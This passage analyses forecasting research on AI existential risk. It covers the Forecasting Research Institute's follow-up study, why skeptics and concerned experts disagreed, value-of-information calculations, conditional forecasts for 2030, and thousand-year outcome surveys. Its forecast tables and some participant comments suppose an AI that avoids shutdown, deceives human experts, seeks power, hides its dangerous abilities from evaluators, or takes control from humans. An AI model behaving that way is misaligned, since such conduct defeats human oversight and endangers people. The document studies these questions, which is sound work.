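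The skeptic who finished at 2% had also become more worried at first. They raised their estimate of the risk from instrumental convergence to 4% after a conversation about it and after learning that someone else in the study was more worried than expected. They later lowered their overall forecast because regulation seemed likely to restrict the open sharing of AI models and slow the technology down.

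Public alarm about AI brought the two groups closer together. Some of the concerned participants became less worried because they thought people would now do something about the danger, while one skeptic became more worried after taking the developers' warnings as evidence that the danger was real.

### Possible explanations for the lack of agreement

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people with the same prior beliefs can't knowingly disagree about a probability. Even if they have seen different evidence, each person's estimate is evidence for the other, so they should keep adjusting until their estimates match. The theorem doesn't apply to people with different priors, and the two groups chose very different precedents. They could therefore have reasoned well and still disagreed, although an argument that was new to them should have moved their estimates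 at least a little.

Scholars who collaborate with their adversaries seldom converge either. In the survey by Isch and colleagues, about 34% of scholars said an adversarial collaboration had changed someone's beliefs, 24% said it hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. One objected that this was the wrong question and that scientists' prior beliefs were irrelevant to science. Two thirds of the follow-up's participants revised their forecasts, but a forecast can record a change too small for anyone to mention in a survey.

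#### Misunderstanding

FRI grouped the arguments that participants listed for each side into themes. When the skeptics described the case for concern, they covered five of the six themes in the concerned participants' own answers. The concerned participants covered four of the skeptics' six. They left out the argument that 2100 is too soon for AI to have become dangerous enough, and mostly left out the doubt that AIs would want to harm large numbers of people, though one suggested that there might be no point in killing everyone. Omitting the timing argument may have mattered, because the two groups expected AI to overtake humans at very different dates.

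These gaps are fairly small. Blake even imitated the other side's tone, writing on its behalf that the skeptics had no convincing answer to instrumental convergence, "their smug dismissiveness notwithstanding". If misunderstanding had been the main cause of the disagreement, people who had learned to state the opposing case this well should have changed their forecasts more.

More effort doesn't seem to have moved estimates much either. The median skeptic spent more than twice as long on the project as the median concerned participant, yet the skeptics' median estimate moved less in both percentage points and log odds. This is a weak test, since the extra hours included time spent writing up forecasts, but it agrees with the finding that the tournament's most active participants rarely changed their minds.

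#### Distrust

Participants may have understood the other side without trusting its judgment. Blake said the concerned group "spends too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity". Some participants also complained that the other group had its facts wrong.

The forecasts put a rough limit on how much either group deferred to the other. If each group had taken a weighted average of its own opening median and the other's, the concerned participants' move from 25% to 20% would imply that they gave the skeptics' median a weight of about 20%. The skeptics' move from 0.10% to 0.12% would imply a weight of less than 0.1% on the concerned group's median. Averaging log odds instead gives much closer weights of 5% and 3%, respectively. Equal weights would have brought both groups to about 12.6% with the first method or 1.8% with the second. Since participants mostly gave other reasons for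 their changes, the true weights were probably lower.

One skeptic doubled a forecast because most people's were higher, citing the "wisdom of the crowds", but still finished at 0.02%, a fifth of where they had started. Participants also expected to learn a lot if their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this more likely reflects trust in those peers' reasoning than a wish to fit in, but they can't tell which from their study.

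Whether the groups should have deferred more is unclear, since neither had a track record on questions about 2100.

#### Motivated reasoning

Rosenberg and colleagues also suggest that people may have reasoned toward conclusions they already preferred. For the tournament, Karger and colleagues favor the related explanation that participants sought to confirm what they already believed. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, where a bad forecast would soon embarrass them.

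That pattern could also be reasonable, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous only when it is far more capable should give ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100.

The follow-up provides some evidence against motivated reasoning among the concerned participants. Three of them lowered their forecasts after prominent figures in AI endorsed their worries, though they could easily have treated the endorsements as a reason to become more worried. Some skeptics also volunteered that their forecasts had been too low or admitted they had little logic behind a revision, which people defending a position don't usually do. Still, nearly all these changes were too small to change anyone's general position, so the evidence doesn't rule out a milder bias.

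### Experiments with other audiences

Most people in the follow-up had probably already heard the main arguments, which may explain more than any of these factors. Two studies have tested how people with less exposure to the arguments respond.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academic researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading one of four short texts, assigned at random. The first was by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, on the problem of giving AI the right goals. The second was a general warning about new technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and the third was a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, used as a baseline, was a magazine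 article on preventing malicious uses of AI that didn't mention extinction.

Readers became very slightly more concerned on average, but the differences weren't statistically significant, and people responded to the warnings much as they did to the magazine article. Field takes this as a sign that people's worldviews resist new arguments. This is weak evidence for that, because each text took less than five minutes to read, and with only 87 people getting past this part of the survey, or about 22 for each text, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

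The survey also found that many AI experts didn't know the basic ideas of AI safety. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term, which doesn't match its detailed results.) Those who knew the term better were less likely to think people overstate catastrophic risks, and Field suggests skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

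Unfamiliarity with the arguments can't explain the views of the skeptics in the follow-up. They had read and discussed the arguments for weeks and could explain instrumental convergence, but their median estimate was still 0.12%. Unfamiliarity may explain the views of machine learning researchers who have never encountered the arguments.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report much more movement. In March 2026 they surveyed people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people there, 89 answered the survey both before and after the event.

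The 89 participants chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which the paper reports as a change from 50% to 70%. This makes the effect look larger than it was, because the median jumps by a whole range when the middle person crosses a boundary. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 participants didn't change their answers.

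The effect depended strongly on what people already knew:

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This fits the idea that arguments mainly change the minds of people who haven't heard them. It also fits the follow-up, where most participants would have belonged in the bottom two rows. The fall in the experts' estimates comes from only two people, so it may well be chance. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to appreciate one of Kestin's counterarguments, that training language models on human data might make them easier to align.

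Unlike in Field's survey, familiarity didn't predict how worried people were when they arrived. If learning the arguments generally made people more concerned, the experts should have started with higher estimates than the newcomers. However, the audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and its opening median was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023.

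The study has more serious limits as evidence of persuasion. It had no control group, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted. People who had just heard a speaker argue for a high number may have felt some pressure to give one, even anonymously. The speaker, Soares, was also an author of the paper, and he leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The paper reports a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favor of a real upward shift, but this only compares a tendency for estimates to rise with no tendency either way, so it doesn't distinguish persuasion from politeness.

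Even taken at face value, the effect on the Harvard audience was not much stronger than the effect on the skeptics. The odds implied by the audience's mean rose by a factor of about 1.3. The same change would raise an estimate of 0.1% to 0.13%, and the skeptics' median finished at 0.12%.

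## Near-term events that would change minds

Eight weeks of argument changed few forecasts in the follow-up, but the participants expected some events to change their minds. They gave conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume something else has happened. FRI could use these to look for the events that mattered most to each side years before anyone knew whether they would occur.

### Measuring what an answer is worth

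An informative question has an answer that would change someone's estimate and that the person isn't already nearly sure of. FRI combined these two conditions in a measure called value of information (VOI). It is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. For an updated estimate *p* and a current estimate *q*, the divergence is

*D*(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)]

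with logarithms to base 10. This is how much a forecaster should expect to gain by switching from *q* to *p*, if *p* is right and the score is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. VOI is the average divergence over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is. With *U* for the catastrophe and *C* for the crux:

VOI = P(*C*) × *D*[P(*U* | *C*), P(*U*)] + P(not *C*) × *D*[P(*U* | not *C*), P(*U*)]

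Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a forecaster called Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. Her estimate would rise to 28% if this happened, which implies a fall to 15.7% if it didn't. The divergence is 0.0080 for the rise and 0.0027 for the fall, so the VOI is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045.

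The best possible question would tell Alice for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone who puts the probability at 20%, that question would have a VOI of 0.217, so her crux provides 2.1% of the maximum. The share is small even though the crux could move her estimate by eight points, because VOI grows roughly with the square of the change and moderate updates therefore get low scores.

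The maximum also depends on a person's starting estimate. It is 0.24 for someone at 25% but only 0.0034 for someone at 0.1%, who is already almost sure of the answer. Someone at 0.1% also can't expect large updates without contradicting themselves, because today's estimate has to equal the average of the possible later ones. They can assign at most a 10% chance to later being at 1% or higher, and at most a 0.4% chance to reaching 25%. FRI therefore reported VOI both in absolute terms and as a percentage of each person's maximum.

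Rosenberg and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had applied these measures to an ongoing debate, so they had little to compare their scores with. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) provide a rough scale in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their minds on AI, wrote 75 questions from the answers, and had eight superforecasters make conditional forecasts. The best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and people responding ineffectually, averaged 6.3% of the maximum score. The best of ten popular AI questions from public forecasting platforms averaged 0.28%. A score of 1% or 2% is therefore quite good compared with existing questions.

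### The 2030 questions and their forecasts

The table covers the follow-up's 33 ten-minute questions and three of its four hour-long ones, omitting the one about transformative growth by 2070. Each row gives the two groups' median probabilities for the event, then their median estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe if the event happened and if it didn't. All figures are percentages from spring 2023, and at least one of the events has happened since.

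| Event by 2030 | Skeptics: chance | Concerned: chance | Skeptics: risk if yes / no | Concerned: risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI forecasts better than the median of ten superforecasters | 19 | 33 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 26 / 21 |
| AI supplies the key steps in solving a famous open mathematical problem | 20 | 10 | 0.12 / 0.1 | 20 / 23.8 |
| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 70 | 65 | 0.12 / 0.12 | 25 / 16 |
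| AI alone writes five published review articles and five top-ten apps | 5 | 20 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 21 / 21 |
| AI assembles a complicated model car | 5 | 20 | 0.2 / 0.12 | 25 / 20 |
| Computing needed for the best results in a major AI field falls 100-fold in a month | 2 | 15 | 0.3 / 0.1 | 32 / 23.1 |
| AI, unasked, writes and deploys software better than itself at writing AI | 2 | 10 | 0.21 / 0.1 | 30 / 20.7 |
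| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown (ten minutes) | 1 | 40 | 0.25 / 0.15 | 20 / 12 |
| The same finding (one hour) | 1 | 25 | 1 / 0.1 | 25 / 22.8 |
| A leading model shows it can deceive human experts over a sustained period | 5 | 15 | 0.22 / 0.1 | 18 / 21.3 |
| Developers try to disable an AI costing $10 million or more after it seeks power | 5 | 30 | 0.2 / 0.12 | 30 / 17.8 |
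| Four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence | 14 | 65 | 0.15 / 0.1 | 21 / 21 |
| At least 40% of a panel from other sciences accept instrumental convergence | 30 | 50 | 0.13 / 0.11 | 21 / 21 |
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage in three days | 3 | 17 | 0.25 / 0.1 | 32 / 22 |
| Two AI disasters, the second much larger (ten minutes) | 0.2 | 9 | 0.32 / 0.1 | 37 / 23.3 |
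| The same two disasters (one hour) | 0.25 | 5 | 1.3 / 0.1 | 17 / 23.4 |
| Half of the ten costliest cyberattacks use AI, and a cyberattack kills or injures 100 people | 10 | 20 | 0.12 / 0.1 | 21 / 21 |
| AI sways a democratic election on its own initiative | 0.3 | 2 | 1 / 0.1 | 20 / 20.9 |
| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20 | 40 | 0.75 / 0.19 | 25 / 25 |
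| The tournament's median superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 5 | 30 | 1 / 0.02 | 28 / 16.7 |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3 | 20 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 6 / 32.4 |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 5 | 5 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 2 / 23.8 |
| A capable language model provably never describes violence | 5 | 10 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 8 / 23.8 |
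| At least 15% of Americans call AI the country's most important problem | 5 | 5 | 0.13 / 0.12 | 25 / 20.5 |
| Supporters of one US party are twice as likely as the other's to call AI a top priority | 20 | 20 | 0.12 / 0.12 | 30 / 16.9 |
| An enforced international pause on AI development lasts six months | 3 | 5 | 0.09 / 0.1 | 9 / 21.8 |
| The US requires testing of AI before deployment | 10 | 80 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 21 / 21 |
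| The US implements at least four of 12 proposed AI policies (ten minutes) | 15 | 65 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 20 / 22.9 |
| The US implements at least five of the same 12 (one hour) | 50 | 36 | 0.1 / 0.14 | 18 / 27.8 |
| An international AI safety body includes the US and China | 15 | 25 | 0.1 / 0.12 | 17 / 22.2 |
| One of the four leading AI laboratories is in a non-democracy | 20 | 10 | 0.18 / 0.21 | 23.8 / 19.4 |
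| AI investment falls to a quarter of its 2021 level or less | 5 | 12 | 0.05 / 0.11 | 10 / 25.8 |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 10 | 25 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 25 / 25 |
| Technology and communications companies exceed 70% of the S&P 500 | 1 | 20 | 0.12 / 0.1 | 24 / 17.1 |
| China and Taiwan fight an armed conflict | 25 | 30 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 22 / 10 |
| Two major powers are formally at war for a year | 2 | 11.5 | 0.2 / 0.12 | 40 / 18.9 |

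The figures in a row are separate medians and may come from different people, so they aren't always consistent with each other. Participants' overall estimates also changed from one question to the next, according to the data in *adversarial-collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's online package for reproducing the study's analysis. A row is most useful for comparing the two conditional risks with each other, not with the group's opening median.

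Whichever event the two sides assumed, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk stayed at least 13 times the skeptics' median. Their estimates should have been similar if they had disagreed mainly about what AI would do by 2030. The skeptics sometimes expected more from AI than the concerned group did. They gave slightly higher probabilities to AI writing long, bug-free programs and twice the probability to AI solving a famous mathematical problem. Learning the answer to either question would barely have changed their estimate of the risk.

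### What each side would learn from

The six questions below were among the most informative for at least one side. The scores are each group's median percentage of the maximum value of information (VOI).

| Question | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters become more worried | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Evaluators find dangerous abilities (one hour) | 0.90% | 1.35% |
| Superforecasters expect technology able to cause extinction | 0.45% | 0.00% |
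| Alignment researchers become less worried | 0.00% | 2.43% |
| War between major powers | 0.00% | 2.04% |
| Theoretical solution to alignment | 0.01% | 1.51% |

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the groups' top cruxes did not overlap, except that both groups wanted to know what their own peers would think. The concerned participants mostly wanted to know about alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend, while the skeptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and actual cases of AI seeking power. McCaslin and colleagues found a similar contrast, in that superforecasters valued questions about concrete harms, while experts valued both those and questions about alignment.

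The conclusion depends partly on FRI's choice to rank the questions by absolute VOI, which put the evaluators' finding eighth for the skeptics among those resolving by 2030. If VOI is instead measured as a percentage of each person's maximum, the same question ranks second for the skeptics and in the top five for the concerned group. Both groups would therefore have found at least one event informative.

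#### Trust in one's own peers

For each group, the most informative question about 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics' median estimate of the risk was 1% if the typical superforecaster came to put it at 5% or more, and 0.02% otherwise. The concerned experts' median was 6% if three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) halved their estimates, and 32% if they didn't.

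Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would have ignored the result, and the other two would have become less worried. Gus said these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". Their arguments for concern hadn't persuaded him, so he saw little reason to follow them if they changed their minds, although he thought it would depend on why they did. The concerned participants were more willing to learn from superforecasters than the skeptics were to learn from alignment researchers.

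But the two questions weren't equally demanding. Superforecasters would have to raise their median from 0.38% to 5%, a 13-fold increase, while the researchers would only have to halve their estimates. The larger change would be better evidence that something important had happened, whoever made it, so the scores don't precisely measure how much less the skeptics trusted the other side.

A crux of this kind also shows whom a person trusts but not what evidence would persuade them, because the question doesn't specify what would have changed their peers' minds.

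The concerned group's question about a theoretical solution to alignment had the same problem. A panel chosen by the concerned group would decide whether a solution existed, and the skeptics' median estimate of the risk was 0.1% either way.

#### Alarming but unlikely events

Some events would change forecasts a great deal but have a low value of information (VOI) because forecasters consider them unlikely. If AI caused a disaster and then a larger one within three years, the median skeptic would put the risk at 1.3%, 13 times the usual figure. But the median skeptic gave those disasters only a 0.25% chance, so the question ranked low. A government choosing which warning signs to monitor might still care about it more than about a question with a higher VOI.

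One of the events that would most reassure the concerned group was the creation of a capable language model that would never describe violence, whatever anyone typed. The group's median estimate of the risk was 8% if developers achieved this and about 24% if they didn't. Although the group wasn't especially worried about violent text, the question required a robust theoretical argument that the model could never fail, and Ume thought developers would need a very advanced understanding of how language models work to provide one.

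#### Questions that moved neither median

Six questions had a median VOI of zero in both groups. They included whether US growth would average at least 4% from 2023 to 2030, whether the government would require testing before deployment, and whether AI would become a partisan issue. At least half the participants in each group expected to learn almost nothing about the risk from the answers, although people often discuss these topics as signs of how AI is going.

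Some participants saw no clear connection between economic growth and catastrophe. Others pointed out that the US economy had grown by more than 4% a year in the late 1990s and could do so again without dramatic help from AI. One thought large gains from AI could be a good sign, because people had controlled it well enough to use it, or a bad sign, because it had become more powerful. For someone who gives these two readings equal weight, they cancel out and the question has no value, even though both are important.

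Other questions failed because of their wording. Both sides thought instrumental convergence mattered, but four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it would not have changed either side's median by much. Ume thought the demonstrations would be easy to produce, and Gus had already reviewed a paper that claimed to provide one. Wesley complained that the answer would depend almost entirely on who was judging. A question may therefore have scored low because it was badly worded, even though its subject was important.

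### The event most likely to bring the sides together

A question can be informative to two people without bringing them closer, so FRI also calculated its value of discrimination (VOD), the amount by which the answer should reduce their disagreement. For two people with estimates *a* and *b*, FRI measured disagreement by adding the divergences in both directions, which simplifies to

*J* = (*a* − *b*) × [log odds of *a* − log odds of *b*]

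VOD is *J* today minus the expected *J* once the answer is known. The two people should converge if VOD is positive and move apart if it is negative. Since they may also disagree about how likely the event is, FRI used the geometric mean of their odds as a compromise. For example, odds of 1 to 1 and 1 to 9 combine to 1 to 3, a probability of 25%.

The best convergent crux was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar project would conclude that leading models could replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid being deactivated. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests whether advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks. The median skeptic gave this conclusion a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. FRI paired every skeptic with every concerned participant, and one of the two versions of this question was the best 2030 crux for 49 of the 121 pairs. The next-best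 question ranked first for seven pairs.

Blake and Yael were the pair with the median result, measured as a share of their initial disagreement:

| | Chance of the finding | Risk today | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (skeptic) | 15% | 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |
| Disagreement (*J*) | | 0.493 | 0.696 | 0.401 |

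The geometric mean of their odds gives a 22.2% chance of the finding. The expected disagreement is therefore 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401, or about 0.466, which is 5.35% lower than today's 0.493.

Rosenberg and colleagues report that the gap would fall from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, a drop of about 1.2 points. They evidently reduced 22.7 by 5.35%, but that percentage applies to *J*, which isn't measured in percentage points. Weighting the two possible gaps by their probabilities gives 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7, so the expected drop is closer to one point.

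#### Why a negative result would do most of the work

If evaluators found these abilities, Blake and Yael would both become more worried, but Yael's estimate would rise much further and the gap between them would widen to 30 points. Their estimates would converge only if evaluators did not find the abilities, because years without such a finding would reassure Yael, while Blake's estimate had little room to fall.

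Even this convergence depends on whose probability one uses. With Yael's forecast of 31.5%, the expected gap after 2030 is still 22.7 points, because people can't expect their own estimates to fall on average. With Blake's forecast of 15%, it is 20.9 points. The expected gap shrinks because the calculation uses a compromise probability lower than Yael's. In effect, VOD is higher for questions on which the two people disagree about what will happen, because at least one of them should be surprised.

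Flint and Riley are a more extreme case. Flint gave the finding a 1% chance and Riley gave it 55%. The geometric mean is 10%, which is far from what either believed. Using that figure, learning the answer should remove 23% of their disagreement. If Riley's 55% is right, it should remove essentially none of the gap in percentage points.

FRI also recalculated the skeptics' value of information (VOI) for each question, using the concerned group's probabilities for the events but the skeptics' own statements about how they would react. The question about evaluators rose from eighth place to second, and its median value grew about 120-fold. So the skeptics would have taken evidence of dangerous abilities seriously but didn't expect to see it.

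#### Reasons for reacting differently

Kim gave the finding only a 0.1% chance, but would have raised their risk estimate from 0.02% to 5% if it happened "for real" and not just in some researcher's toy test. This unlikely case therefore accounted for a quarter of Kim's original estimate. Gus would have gone from 0.5% to 5%, reasoning that models with these abilities would be hard to control and on the way to acting independently.

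James was less impressed because a model could have the abilities in a very weak form, the question didn't require it to use them outside a test or harm anyone, and people would probably respond by improving their safeguards. Blake thought the finding would be better evidence of whether evaluators could push a model into suspicious behavior than of what it would do unprompted. He and Eve also suspected that safety organizations would have an incentive to report a positive result.

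Some of the concerned participants would have become *less* worried. Zoe thought the finding would show that people were running good tests. Ume's forecast would have dropped from 60% to 3%, the largest fall of all, because Ume thought a dangerous model with these abilities would have good reason to hide them. Ume gave a positive result a 6% chance, mostly from scenarios in which the model was safe and simply cooperated with the test.

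Riley thought the finding would improve the chance of an adequate policy response but also mean less time before AI became dangerous. It would therefore narrow the disagreement within some pairs and widen it within others, and for many pairs the expected change was zero.

The researchers highlight one other convergent crux, which is whether the computing power needed for the best results in a major field of AI would fall 100-fold within a month. Both sides saw such a fall as a sign that AI was improving itself. Learning whether it had happened would have removed only 1.4% of the median pair's disagreement, and most of that reduction would again have come from learning that it had not.

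#### The event most likely to divide them

The most divergent crux, whether alignment researchers would halve their estimates, was also the most informative for the concerned group. The median pair on this question was Riley, whose risk estimate was 30%, and Claire, whose estimate was 0.0000001%. Riley gave the event a 20% chance and would have lowered the risk estimate to 15% if it happened or raised it to about 34% if it didn't. Claire gave the event a 1% chance and would have kept the same risk estimate either way.

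If the researchers did become less worried, Riley would move toward Claire. But the combined probability of this is only about 5%, and in the much likelier case Riley would move further away. Their disagreement should therefore grow by 10.3%. (Claire's figure matches an opening forecast that one skeptic later corrected as a typing error. Using the corrected figure of 0.0001% gives 10.8%, so the mistake hardly matters here.)

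Riley could learn a lot from the researchers' opinions without getting closer to settling the argument with Claire. To reduce disagreement about AI, a funder would do better to pay for tests that both sides accept than for more work on the question one side favors.

### How far to trust the conditional forecasts

Giving forecasters an hour instead of ten minutes sometimes reversed a result. In the short version of the question about two AI disasters, the concerned group's median risk estimate was higher if the disasters happened (37%) than if they didn't (23%). In the long version, it was lower if they happened (17%) than if they didn't (23%). Individual answers in the concerned group ranged from 6% to 90%, so the median doesn't reflect a shared view of what the disasters would mean.

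Forecasts on the policy questions changed even more strangely. In the ten-minute version, the median skeptic gave a 15% chance that the US would implement at least four of 12 policies proposed by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. In the hour-long version, the median skeptic gave a 50% chance to at least five of the same 12, even though that is a stricter threshold. The median concerned expert's forecast fell from 65% to 36%. The wording and deadline differed slightly, and fewer people answered some of the short questions, but these changes are a good reason not to read much into any single ten-minute forecast.

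FRI also tested how much the rankings depended on chance. It repeatedly drew new groups of 11 from the original participants, with the same person allowed more than once, and ranked the questions again. The concerned group's question about alignment researchers stayed near the top almost every time. The skeptics' question about superforecasters ranked above any given other question in about three quarters of the samples, but the order of many of their other questions was mostly random. FRI discarded 13 of 647 sets of forecasts because they were inconsistent or implied an implausible certainty, and four of these were about superforecasters changing their minds.

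Counting only each person's best question raises the median score to 5.3% of the maximum for the concerned group and 9.5% for the skeptics. But the highest of more than 30 noisy scores tends to be an overestimate, so these figures are probably too high.

People may also misjudge how they will react. The concerned participants often expected particular policies to have little effect on their estimates, yet three of them became less worried during the study because policymakers and the public were paying attention. The concerned group's median estimate fell by five points in eight weeks, while its median participant had expected a fall of only about two points if evaluators found no dangerous abilities by the end of 2030.

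Most participants seem to have treated each event as evidence of how high the risk was, rather than as a cause of higher or lower risk. Someone might become more worried after the US passed strict AI laws, because lawmakers had presumably seen something alarming, while still thinking that the laws helped. A government therefore can't use the conditional forecasts to determine which policies would reduce the risk. Participants may also have imagined different versions of the same event. A skeptic might picture an AI that resists shutdown in some technical sense, while a concerned participant might picture one that holds out against a powerful government. Both might still react the same way to the actual event.

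FRI didn't ask how people would respond to several events together. If ten questions each independently removed 5% of the remaining disagreement, they would remove about 40% in total. But if evaluators find dangerous abilities, it is also more likely that developers will have to disable an AI, so the second event would teach people less once they knew about the first. The low score for each question still doesn't rule out a large change of mind by 2030 if the answers to many of the questions point the same way.

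## Disagreement over the long run and over what counts as evidence

None of the events up to 2030 that FRI asked about would have removed much of the disagreement. FRI also surveyed both groups about the longer run, as far as 3023, at a participant's suggestion.

### The thousand-year survey

The groups agreed about how capable AI would become. FRI defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by a panel of US economists. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance of this by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

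The skeptics and the concerned experts disagreed about what would happen next. The table gives the median forecasts that Rosenberg and colleagues report for 2100. Well-being is the average score, out of 10, that people in the median country give their own lives. In the 2023 rankings, that country was Bolivia, with 5.7.

| Outcome by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| People use powerful AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
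| Powerful AI causes extinction intentionally | 0.02% | 12% |
| Powerful AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect | 0.01% | 3% |
| Population falls by more than half, without extinction | 1% | 5% |
| Well-being below 4, mainly because people misuse AI | 4% | 2% |
| Well-being below 4, mainly because of AI itself | 2.5% | 1% |
| Well-being from 4 to 8 | 25.5% | 10% |
| Well-being above 8 | 13.5% | 38% |
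| People develop powerful AI but don't widely deploy it | 20.4% | 4% |
| Nobody develops powerful AI | 10% | 12% |

(These are separate medians, so the columns don't add up to 100%.)

The concerned participants gave extinction a far higher probability than the skeptics did, but they also gave nearly three times the skeptics' probability to a world in which the median country is happier than top-ranked Finland was in 2023. The skeptics put more weight on futures between these extremes, and on people using AI to make life miserable, for example through a global surveillance state.

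FRI then grouped the first six outcomes in the table and asked when one of them might occur.

| Severe bad outcome from AI | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The last row is the source of the often-quoted totals of 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group. (Adding up the skeptics' three periods gives almost 40%, again because the medians come from different people.)

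Assuming that nothing on the list has happened yet, the concerned group's figures imply a risk of about 0.56% a year until 2100, 0.05% a year in the following century, and almost nothing after that. The skeptics' figures imply 0.10%, 0.14%, and 0.03% a year for the same periods. Pascal, a concerned participant, had guessed at this difference in timing on the forum, writing that his side saw this century as a "time of perils" while the skeptics expected a fairly steady risk.

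Rosenberg and colleagues take the survey as substantial evidence that the groups disagree less over longer periods and about a wider range of harms. The groups' totals look similar but consist mostly of different outcomes. Before 2100, low well-being accounts for about 6.5 of the skeptics' 7.6 points, whereas extinction accounts for most of the concerned group's risk. FRI didn't ask which of the six outcomes people expected after 2100. The two groups may therefore agree that AI is fairly likely to go badly at some point without agreeing on which outcome to expect.

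### From powerful AI to AI in charge

FRI also asked when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the skeptics. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never".

The skeptics therefore expected AI to outperform people at nearly all mental work by 2100, but they expected another 350 years to pass before it took over. They attributed some of the delay to slow progress in robotics, slow adoption of new technology, and the few important tasks that would still need people. They also described futures in which powerful AI never takes charge. It might remain a tool, with effects more like those of the internet, or human institutions and other AIs might keep it under control. People and AI might gradually merge, so that nobody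 could say which was in charge. A disaster might also destroy much of civilization, and the survivors might then control AI or decide not to build it again.

James, a skeptic, told the concerned participant Stella that he would see the risk very differently if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. He expected it to take a long time to develop AI far beyond human level, some time before that AI became misaligned, and then a long time before it could kill everyone. Blake, the skeptic who had compared AI warnings with Y2K, mentioned giving a 4% chance of extinction by 2200 on another forecasting platform. That is at least 20 times Blake's figure for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100.

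Slow adoption can plausibly explain a delay of decades, but it's hard to see how it explains 350 years. The Forecasting Research Institute lists this gap among its unresolved questions. Part of the explanation may be that the median date of 2450 probably reflects doubt about whether AI will ever take over, as well as a belief that it will take centuries. Someone who thinks AI will probably remain a tool, but isn't sure, has to give a very late date or say "never". The three "never" answers also pushed the median later, because they count as later than any date.

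The disagreement also can't be entirely about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to be in charge by 2045 but gave a 60% chance that none of the six bad outcomes would happen in the next thousand years. For both groups, much depended on what AI would do with its power.

### Explosive growth as a good or bad sign

The two groups' forecasts of transformative growth (more than 15% in a year) by 2070 did not overlap. The concerned participants gave a median probability of 43%, with answers ranging from 15% to 75%. The skeptics gave a median of 2%, with answers ranging from 0.1% to 11.2%.

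The concerned group would have learned more from this question than from any of those about 2030. Its median value of information was 8.9% of the maximum, compared with 0.02% for the skeptics. But participants disagreed about which way the answer should move them:

| If transformative growth happened | More worried | Less worried | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Concerned | 5 | 6 | 0 |

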